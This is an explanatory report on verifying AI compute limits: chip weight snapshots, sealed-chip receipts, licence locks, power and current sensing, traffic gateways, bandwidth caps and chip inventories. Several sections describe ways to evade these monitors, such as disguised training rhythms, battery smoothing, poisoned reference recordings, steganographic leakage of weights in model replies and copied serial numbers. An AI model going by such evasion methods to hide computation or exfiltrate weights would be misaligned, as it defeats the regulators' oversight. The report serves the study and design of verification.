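The proven work must also still account for all of the chips' time. Inference can make this harder because chips that serve customers often wait for data from memory or for the next request. If the 20,000 chips in the example averaged 10% utilization, they would perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of inference in 90 days. If the regulator assumed 50% utilization, this work would account for only 20% of the chip-hours, even if the developer had proved every reply. The regulator would need other evidence, such as physical signatures, that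 the chips did no training in the remaining time.

A more basic objection is that a lot of inference is part of training, especially in reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer that uses 95% of its compute, all verified, to generate and score attempts, and the other 5%, in secret data centres, to calculate the updates. These proportions are plausible. By the earlier estimates for reinforcement learning, updates would take about 5% of the compute if the developer scored 28 attempts for every one it trained on.

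This objection is strongest against systems that try to prevent training by restricting communication between servers, because generating attempts requires little communication. A rule that fixed the permitted weights would be harder to evade. After the first secret update, the verified chips could not legally run the new model, so they could only generate attempts with the old one. Those attempts would become less useful as the new model diverged from the old model. But the permitted model could still generate unlimited training data for a hidden student model.

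Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that how growing inference compute affects governance depends on whether the compute serves outside users or feeds training inside the lab. A proof of inference does not distinguish between these uses, since the same model could write the same text for either. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider a simple division into training and inference too coarse for most rules. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, will not be enough.

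On 1 December 2026, Lui cautioned against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She does not call it useless, and she accepts that verifying training is arguably harder. But verified training would allow some training to continue, whereas an inference-only rule applied to every large cluster would amount to a pause.

That makes the choice partly political. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as competition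 with China allowed.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that nobody could enforce an inference-only treaty with today's tools. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm they stayed shut. Working verification would allow the data centres to reopen and serve customers during the pause.

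## Chip logs checked against training transcripts

Compute accounting can show that a developer's declaration omits some work, but not what that work was. Under Shavit's 2023 proposal, inspectors look for traces of the work itself. Each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer must use proofs of learning to explain every fingerprint an inspector finds. The inspector decides which chips the proofs must cover.

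### From a snapshot to a transcript

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so training software splits them into pieces called shards and gives one to each chip. Each chip updates its shard after every training step, so its memory always holds a recent result of the run.

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the work at random moments, copies the shard to the developer's own storage and hashes the copy. It saves the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server the regulator trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.

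The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including small ones. At regular intervals it reports the hashes its chips have logged, together with a hash of the transcript that explains each one. The inspector then picks chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. For each chip, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre can remove the disks and send the servers to a neutral site.

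The two sides test the explanations on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connections. The developer loads its data, settings and checkpoints, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes reported earlier. The cluster then repeats a segment of the training and compares the result with the shard that the chip logged. The regulator learns only whether the test passed. It can also use the cluster to check whether the run broke any rules.

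One shard is enough to identify a run. Even if every weight is rounded to a single bit, a shard has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so an unrelated run would practically never produce the same shard.

Suppose a developer trains a secret model on some of its registered chips. Some of these chips log hashes of the secret weights, and an inspector selects one of those chips to check. The developer can hand over the true transcript, which reveals the run, or try to forge another that produces the same shard of weights. If it provides neither, the regulator knows that the chip held weights from a run the developer won't account for. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, like in a financial audit.

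A snapshot creates a log entry that the developer has to explain. Voluntary proofs cannot provide this evidence, because the developer would not volunteer one for a secret run. A secret run on registered chips leaves some logged hashes that no declared run can honestly explain, so the two-worlds argument no longer applies to it.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the secret run used 5,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips. Each random inspection has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that took no part. If every participating chip logged a snapshot during the run, the chance that 90 inspections all miss is

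0.95^90 ≈ 0.01

A regulator who thought there was a 10% chance of an unlogged training run would lower that estimate to about 0.1% after 90 clean inspections, whereas a valid proof of the declared run would leave it at 10%.

The condition about logging matters most for short runs. Shavit assumes each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At 50% utilization, 5,000 H100s need about 47 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and fewer than 1% of them would log nothing in that time. In a ten-day run, 37% would log nothing, and the chance of missing the run would rise to about 6%.

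Shavit's general formula for the number of inspections, s, in each inspection period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (T_m / T)

with q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the compute of the forbidden run, a is the FLOP that one chip performs per day, and T is the length of the run in days. C is the number of chips the developer owns, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and T_m is the length of the inspection period in days. The run needs H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the share of the developer's chips that took part. The last factor in q is the chance that a participating chip logged a snapshot within one inspection period.

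The table gives Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detection, with inspections every 30 days. The runs are OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and two hypothetical larger models, each spread over a year.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
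| Model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The 280-billion-parameter model is almost exactly at the limit in the opening case. Training it over a year would occupy 314 H100s, or 0.3% of a stock of 100,000. These figures are low estimates because they assume that the chips run at their peak rate. At 50% utilization, the run would need twice as many chips, and an inspector would be twice as likely to draw one.

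Changing the number of chips does not help the developer avoid detection much. If the developer uses fewer chips for longer, each chip has more chances of being inspected. Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time increases the chance of detection, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

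Several developers working together are harder to catch. If ten companies each had 100,000 chips and contributed 500 of them to a secret run, 90 inspections at one company would miss it 64% of the time. Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as a single stock, which takes many more inspections. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number grows with the stock, so 50 million such chips would require about 1,160 inspectors.

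Snapshots from early in a run are weaker evidence, because the developer could explain one with a truthful transcript that stops at that point and leaves out the rest of the run. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice H. To catch runs at 10^25, the regulator would have to set H at 5 × 10^24, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

### Chips and runs that the logs miss

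When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs. Governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Developers could also train on consumer graphics cards, although slow connections between the cards make large runs much less efficient. This unmonitored hardware sets a minimum size for the runs the system can detect. The system does not cover small runs, including fine-tuning that makes an existing model more dangerous.

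Even on chips with the right firmware, programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to find them. One solution is to let a chip run only programs approved by a server that the regulator trusts. But AI chips also do work unrelated to AI, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a job is training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer allows the regulator to monitor, and the developer could secretly train a model on the others.

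Exempting small data centres would also help, because there are so many of them. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips may be hard to exempt, because better distributed training methods let developers combine many small sites.

Inspectors also cannot sample a chip that is missing from the register, so the second cluster in world B would go unnoticed unless somebody tracked its chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run on its monitored one. The paper suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods that may have come from such research. Shavit's transcripts could supply some of the material for this review,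 but only after the run had begun.

### Tampered chips and forged transcripts

A commenter on the LessWrong forum, tjade273, criticized Shavit's proposal, arguing that owners can tamper with their chips and that the protocol for checking transcripts does not exist.

tjade273 points out that academics routinely break SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from a computer's owner. An owner with the equipment of a university laboratory could write false logs or extract the secret key that a chip uses to sign them. Some attacks are hard to repeat on many chips, but a single effective one could leave a whole generation of chips uncontrollable.

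Shavit agrees that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, so his design includes inspections in person and doesn't rely on the chips to report remotely. Most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. To hide the run on 5,000 chips, the developer would have to alter nearly all of them, and an inspector who found an altered chip in the sample would have evidence as incriminating as an unexplained snapshot. Even if inspectors recognized only half of the altered chips, 90 inspections would miss the run about 10% of the time.

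*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reaches a similar conclusion by considering different attackers. Companies would mostly look for flaws in software. A state could open up a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible. The paper therefore recommends tamper-evident chips rather than requiring tamper-proof ones.

This answers the objection only for attacks that have to be repeated chip by chip. A software flaw can be exploited on every chip with little extra effort and may leave no physical mark. A state might also insert a backdoor into every chip during design or manufacture. tjade273's warning still applies to these attacks. One defence is to publish the design of the security circuits and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips, but Baker and colleagues list reliable comparison as an unsolved problem.

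The other criticism concerns what Shavit calls a proof of training transcript. He defines it as a protocol that accepts honest transcripts with high probability, requires limited computation from the regulator, and makes a convincing forgery take very large resources. This is harder to achieve than proof of learning, partly because the forger carried out the true run and has its full transcript. Shavit leaves constructing such a protocol to future research. According to tjade273, doing so would require substantial advances in cryptography, since general-purpose proofs take far longer to produce than the computation they prove.

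Shavit's design avoids that cost by repeating segments on the trusted cluster, although it gives up a mathematical guarantee. He suggests several ways to make forgery risky:

- The regulator can keep some of its tests secret, so the developer has to submit a transcript without knowing what it must withstand.
- The firmware can log a hash of the data and settings before the run begins. At that point the developer cannot know which weights a later snapshot will contain, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that leads to them.
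- Starting weights generated from a short seed, as described earlier, would stop the developer from passing off a snapshot of trained weights as a random starting point.

Logging the data in advance may not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run. An unexplained snapshot is stronger evidence than an explained one, because a regulator who accepts an explanation relies on tests, such as those of Choi and colleagues, that a well-funded forger might pass.

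### Signed receipts from sealed chips

Later designs would have the hardware do more of the checking. Petrie and colleagues propose sealed units in which a monitoring processor, which they call a "guarantee processor", would issue a signed receipt with each result, recording the data and amount of computation used to produce it.

Such a receipt is a form of attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and what it runs. The H100 can already attest to its software, using a key that Nvidia builds in at the factory. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that software-based attestation does not stop a developer from running other software without attesting to it. A missing attestation is suspicious only if the chip must produce one for all its work, and the guarantee processor is meant to enforce that requirement.

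Suppose three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 10^24 FLOP to a model. Their processors could combine the receipts into a single receipt showing only that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would not have to reveal the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

Adding up the receipts can count the same operations twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back, the total is 3,000, but A would get 5,000 if it added B's total to its own. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne have each processor keep a list with a separate count for every chip that contributed, and update an entry only when it receives a higher count. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

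A developer could still bring in the results of earlier work disguised as outside data. To prevent this, the processor would hash all incoming data, and the developer would need an auditor's signature confirming where the data came from. Alternatively, the developer could have to wait before using outside data. With a three-month wait and a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

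These rules would partly solve the problem of the hidden teacher. Text that a teacher wrote on sealed chips would come with a receipt showing the teacher's compute. But the auditor would still have to judge who or what had written any text from an unsealed cluster, since it would have no receipt. Rejected drafts could also go uncounted, because a chip whose drafts were all discarded sends nothing to the rest of the cluster.

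Receipts for everything a set of chips did could be used in compute accounting to support a negative claim, such as that no unlogged training run took place on those chips. The guarantee processors could also certify that a chip was idle, which would remove one uncertainty from the accounting.

To issue a truthful receipt, the guarantee processor needs accurate information about what the chip did. Petrie and Aarne favour building the processor into the network controller, the component that handles data passing between servers. From there, the processor could observe this traffic, read parts of the chip's memory and recompute a random sample of the results. They would like it to be powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

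The processor could instead sit inside the high-bandwidth memory that holds the weights, where it could take snapshots and check calculations with less reliance on the AI chip. All leading AI chips need this memory, and it is simpler than most other components, so one design could work for several makes of chip. Today's memory has little or no programmable computing ability, although manufacturers such as Samsung are trying to add it. A plug-in card could read the memory of existing chips, but the data would first pass through other components, so a skilled owner might falsify it.

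### Chips that block unapproved work

If a guarantee processor can check a claim, it can probably enforce it as a rule. For example, it could block any operation that would take a training run past 10^25 FLOP. The chip could also require an operating licence, a signed file that expires after perhaps three months. Expiry is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because an owner could block a shutdown command.

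*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two other versions. In one, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance. In the other, about 10,000 tiny circuits each control an essential part of the chip and stop it when their licence runs out. The circuits would take up an estimated less than 1% of an H100, but according to the paper, they would probably need more space once they included protection against common attacks.

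A working lock would prevent a forbidden run, so the regulator would not have to discover it afterwards. But a lock needs stronger physical protection than a log. A log needs only a seal that shows tampering, because the developer wants to appear compliant. If the chip is locked, a developer that no longer cares about appearing compliant could break such a seal and carry on training. The case around a locked chip must therefore disable the chip before anyone can get past it, for example by discharging a capacitor into the chip's circuits. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best cases available today. A case for an AI chip would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

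A lock also enforces only what the processor can detect. Some AI systems consist of several networks that each handle different kinds of request, so a developer could train each network below the limit and combine them later. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be weaker than a single large model and suggest allowing for this workaround when setting the limit.

Locks are politically harder to accept than logs, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several states and guaranteeing a minimum set of uses that nobody can revoke. But if that minimum contained a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

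### What manufacturers would have to supply

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. The table compares these ratings with what each mechanism needs from manufacturers.

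| Mechanism | What manufacturers must supply | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots and transcripts | Firmware that logs weights, and chips that reject unsigned or outdated firmware | Requires R&D |
| Attestation | Built-in keys and a secure start-up process, both present on the H100 | Near-term for commercial use; requires R&D to resist states |
| FLOP counters on the chip | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Requires R&D |
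| Sealed chips with receipts | A guarantee processor with access to the chip's data, and a secure case | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Circuits that check licences and disable the chip | Requires R&D |
| Training that needs several parties' approval | Chips that start a run only with every required signature | Speculative |

The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia intended them for debugging, and firmware can access them. The counters might be good enough for domestic rules if the data centre cooperates. Attestation also needs more development. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version covered a single server, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

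Updating the firmware on existing chips could be fastest, but these chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an outside group cannot install it alone. Building the guarantee processor into new chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier training. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the new chips would take over between late 2030 and late 2034.

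Adding a modified network controller to existing servers could take two to four years if the controller proved easy to integrate. Petrie and Aarne outline such a project, costing $10 million to $100 million. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are now building. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need to be replaced before on-chip checks can be trusted. They think external devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable.

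## Power meters, current sensors and network taps

A power meter clamped around a data centre's supply cable measures current regardless of who made the chips or what software they run. Chip logs, by contrast, depend on the operator's own software to read the chip's built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent the readings, or replay those of a permitted job while running a forbidden one. A regulator can avoid this problem by using the external devices that Baker and colleagues suggest for existing hardware, but only if it has access to the building.

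### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on each step together. They draw a lot of power while they compute, then less while they exchange their results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published estimates in which computing fills 55 to 80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because servers keep adding and removing customers' requests.

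The rhythm of a real run also drifts. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow the run for seconds or hours. In simulations, a standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues instead use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving frequency. They cut a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each, and measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies in each frame. A program then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

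V = (1/N) × (ΣL − ΣJ)

Here N is the number of frames. L is the strength of the fluctuation at the chosen frequency compared with the typical level in that frame, on a logarithmic scale. J is the number of frequency steps the path jumps from one frame to the next. A slowly drifting rhythm gives a high score because it stays strong and needs few jumps. Inference also produces strong fluctuations, but their frequencies change haphazardly from frame to frame, so any path that follows them needs many jumps, which lower its score.

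The simulated data centre had one main job, which took 90% of the power available for AI work, and several small training and fine-tuning runs. The program had to tell whether the main job was training or inference. It detected at least 96% of the main training runs, even those with the largest drift, and raised false alarms in 1% of the recordings where the main job was inference. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

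### Disguised training

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising a training run. The program still detected at least 95% of five-minute recordings in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. Only disguises that made the training steps very irregular hid more than 5% of recordings, and the best of these hid 73%.

But a large run lasts for weeks, so the regulator can combine many recordings. A false-alarm rate of 1% would give about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, which makes a single alarm weak evidence. Kimpson and colleagues therefore calculate p for each recording, the share of recordings from an innocent site that would score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

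e = 1 / (2√p)

A recording in the top 1% has a factor of 5, while an average one, with p = 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7. The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five recordings in a row from the top 1% would raise an alarm, since 5^5 is 3,125. At an innocent site, the chance of ever raising an alarm is below one in 1,000, as long as one recording's score does not affect the next.

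This test detected 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. Nearly all the others would have gone undetected no matter how long the test ran, because their recordings looked too much like ordinary work.

The disguise made training less efficient, though it did not slow the chips down. In experiments with a language model of 30 million parameters, the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same prediction error, or 81% more after tuning the settings. A run with a less effective disguise needed 267% more. The extra compute would be expensive but not prohibitive for a determined state. A 93% increase would extend the 47-day run on 5,000 H100s described earlier to about 90 days, but nobody has measured the increase at that scale.

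### What the simulations leave open

The power data came from a model of a data centre, because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they devised the inference part and have not compared it with real recordings. Measurements from a single chip are a poor substitute, because the large swings in power come from many chips exchanging data. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

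A hidden run might also use a much smaller share of the site's power than the main job in the simulations, which used at least a fifth. A run on 5,000 chips at a site with 100,000 would use about 5%.

The method detects a regular cycle, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested five other kinds of load with a training-like cycle, including regularly timed inference requests, and their classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. Processing large batches of text overnight could also be mistaken for training. A regulator would need to investigate such alarms by other means, or learn in advance which regular loads to expect at each site.

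Batteries could flatten the power draw and erase the rhythm. Operators may install them innocently, to protect the electricity grid from the swings. The regulator could place its meter between the batteries and the chips, but this requires access further inside the building.

### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor closer to the chip picks up much finer detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They took 10 million readings a second and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their program separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models new to it. Training stood out mainly because of the weight update at the end of each step, when the chip spends most of its time moving data and draws less power.

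They then recorded the same models with four kinds of disguise, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. For three of the four, the program caught at least 99% of the recordings even when it had learned only from the other disguises. It caught 48 to 88% of the fourth, hardest kind, and at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip in power during weight updates.

A regulator cannot collect examples of every possible disguise, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson) fits a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, here inference and idling. The model flags anything that looks different as suspicious. The study used 23.4 hours of current recordings from a single chip. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise.

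Kimpson also tested the model as a continuous monitor, with training hidden in short episodes between stretches of declared inference. It detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. The regulator could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once. He did not test an operator who studies the monitor and adapts to it.

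The monitor also depends on a reference recording that contains all of the permitted activity and nothing else. If the recording omits a permitted activity, false alarms make the mistake obvious. When Kimpson omitted idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising any false alarms, so nobody has a reason to suspect a fault.

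Cryptography can help with only part of this problem. A published hash of the reference recording would stop the operator from swapping the recording later, but a recording that was corrupted before it was hashed would still match its hash. An independent party has to control what the chip runs while the sensor makes the recording, and check afterwards that the sensor is still on the right cable.

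### Estimating the amount of computation

Unless a rule forbids all training, the regulator also needs to know how much computing took place, as in the accounting methods described earlier. Power readings are much less useful for this purpose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the total energy that a perfect meter would record:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

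C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each operation takes, and E₀ is the energy the chip uses for everything else. The meter measures only the total, E. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A declared job of 10^25 operations could therefore take 11 to 22 trillion joules. If the regulator had to accept 22 trillion joules as honest, a job that took only 11 trillion would leave enough energy for about 4 × 10^24 hidden operations, at the lowest energy per operation measured for realistic model work.

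The uncertainty is the largest amount of hidden work that would fit the reading, divided by what the chip could do at its peak rate. With only a power meter and confirmation of the declared number format, this ratio could be as high as 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use the faster 8-bit format. This is a cautious upper limit, and it includes operations on zeros that would not train anything. But a test on an A100 did hide work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

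The share falls to 5.9% if the regulator can also rerun the declared work on similar hardware and observe how fast the operator's chips are running. This figure also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the measured language-model components. No method of observing the chips' speed is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the work hardly improves on using the power meter alone.

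Kimpson and colleagues do not extend these results to a whole site. The cluster of 20,000 chips in the accounting example could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at its peak rate. If the results did carry over to that cluster, hidden work of 41% would be 6.4 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the limit. Hidden work of 5.9% would be 9.2 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit.

### Recording everything that enters or leaves

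A secret model is of little use to its developer if it can never leave the data centre or respond to queries from outside. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose, as mentioned earlier, hashing all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. The traffic would pass through a gateway that sends the auditor only the hashes, and the operator would have to store the original data.

Later, the auditor could pick any hash and ask the operator to explain it. The operator would send the stored data to a secure checking facility. Like Shavit's trusted cluster, the facility would check the data against the hash, repeat the declared computation and report only whether the results match. For example, if the data were a customer's question and a model's reply, running the declared model on the question should give that reply. Unlike the taps in the proof design of June 2026, the gateway does not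 record messages between servers.

Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The cable that carries the hashes to the auditor contains an optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light into two identical copies. The operator reads one copy to confirm that no trade secrets are leaving with the hashes. Another splitter lets the auditor check that the operator's equipment has not altered the hashes.

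An operator could still hide a message in details of the traffic that the hashes do not cover, such as the timing of packets. The gateway therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites unused or freely chosen header fields. Some of these fields need random numbers, and whoever chose the numbers could use them to send a message. So the operator and the auditor each commit to a number, then reveal their numbers and combine them. Because each commits before seeing the other's number, neither can control the result.

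The biggest remaining gap is in the replies. The checking facility has to tolerate small rounding differences when it repeats a model's work, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second. Leaking the 200 GB model from the opening case would then take about 11 hours. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this gap.

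The auditor would also need to check a lot of traffic. If each token travels in a packet of about 200 bytes, the same site would send out roughly 7 million GB a day. A 200 GB model sent openly among the replies would make up 0.003% of that. To have a 99% chance of finding part of the model, the auditor would need to challenge about 160,000 equal-sized blocks picked at random from that day's traffic.

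The gateway does not prevent hidden computation. A developer could train a secret model inside the site and use it there, then smuggle out the useful results if they were small enough. The best settings from 200 trial runs, for example, might fit in a few hundred bytes. Cankaya and colleagues accept that stopping every bit from leaking out is probably impossible, and suggest combining the gateway with compute accounting and taps inside the cluster.

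The hashes keep the evidence from being changed unnoticed, but they cover only the cables that pass through the gateway. The design assumes that the building has no other cable and no hidden radio transmitter, so inspectors have to check for both. An undeclared site, like the second cluster in world B, would have no gateway. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

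### Small groups of chips with slow connections

A regulator could make the connections too slow for large training runs instead of recording the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data at full speed, perhaps 400 billion bits a second, but each group's connection to the outside would carry only 1 million bits a second. An inspector could check the cables and switches, and cameras could watch them between visits, without anyone seeing the developer's code, data or weights.

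This works because training moves far more data than inference. When several groups train copies of the same model, each group must regularly send the changes it calculates for every weight and receive the combined changes from the others. For Llama 3.1 405B, this comes to about 810 GB in each direction every 6.2 seconds. A group that serves customers only has to receive their text and send replies. The table compares the data that must pass through a group's outside connection.

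| Use of the connection | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB |
| Training adapted to slow connections | 13.1 MB |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB |
| Inference with text | 85 KB |

The second row assumes that developers can exchange data 100 times less often and compress it 100-fold. At the proposed limit, even this adapted training would take about 100 times as long. A group could still train a model by itself, but 128 H100s at 50% utilization would need about five years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

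The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Images and video might not fit through the slow connection. Loading the full Llama model into a group would take 75 days, so the proposal includes a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Developers could misuse these periods to combine the groups' training results, but each group would by then have completed about 28,000 steps on its own. In one experiment the proposal cites, performance had already suffered after 500 steps. The regulator could also let through only files whose hashes match declared models.

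A harder problem is that training needs less and less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that the value of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because developers can now distribute large-scale training over connections with about a hundredth of the previous bandwidth. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. He found that 34 groups of 16 chips, using about $31 million of hardware, could do training equivalent to 10^25 FLOP at a single site. The slow connections roughly tripled the cost. Because each group has too little memory for a model of the ideal size, the resulting model would only be comparable to a well-designed one trained with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

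Rahman's simulation used connections 100 times faster than the proposed limit, so it shows only that a much looser limit would fail. It also relies on a real training run, in which the developers of the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B compressed the data 146-fold with almost no loss of quality. That run shows that the 100-fold compression the 2024 proposal assumed, based on fine-tuning experiments, is also realistic for pre-training. Another 100-fold reduction in communication would let training run at nearly full speed within the proposed limit. The regulator could not tighten the limit much without also slowing down inference, unless it required operators to compress the text.

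## Finding chips that were never declared

Meters, gateways and slow connections work only in buildings that the regulator knows about, so they would miss a run on the second cluster in world B. The size of that run depends on four numbers:

hidden compute = undeclared chips × peak rate × utilization × time

For 10,000 undeclared chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the result is

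10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is three times the limit in the opening case. About 3,200 such chips could reach the limit in 90 days, and 800 could reach it in a year.

Better checks on declared chips would barely reduce the amount of training a developer could hide on undeclared ones and declared ones combined. Suppose proofs of training and compute accounting leave only 10^24 FLOP unexplained on the declared cluster, but the regulator cannot rule out 10,000 undeclared chips. The developer's hidden work could then be as much as 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Perfect accounts of the declared cluster would lower that figure by only 3%.

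### Building an inventory

A regulator can search for hidden data centres, or it can count all AI chips and see which are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends doing both but relying mainly on the count. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers can increasingly link several sites for one run, so the absence of a large site does not rule out a large run. But chips come from only a few factories.

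Shavit notes that in 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with the fine circuits that efficient training needs. A group of governments could watch the key machines in each plant by video and learn of new plants by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

These plants produce wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips. A larger number of other companies cut up the wafers and package the chips. Shavit proposes a chain of custody that makes the most recent holder responsible for anything that disappears. When a chip reaches its final owner, a registry would link its unique number to that owner, who would have to report any later resale or damage. Shavit's random chip inspections would also test the registry.

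The regulator can then calculate

missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips proved destroyed

Each term can be wrong, because a plant might make chips that it does not record and inspectors might count chips that are not there. Gregory Allen told a US House committee about a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, into how smugglers prepared for inspections. The smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other servers. An inspector could avoid this trick by reading the number stored in the chip itself instead of the label on the server.

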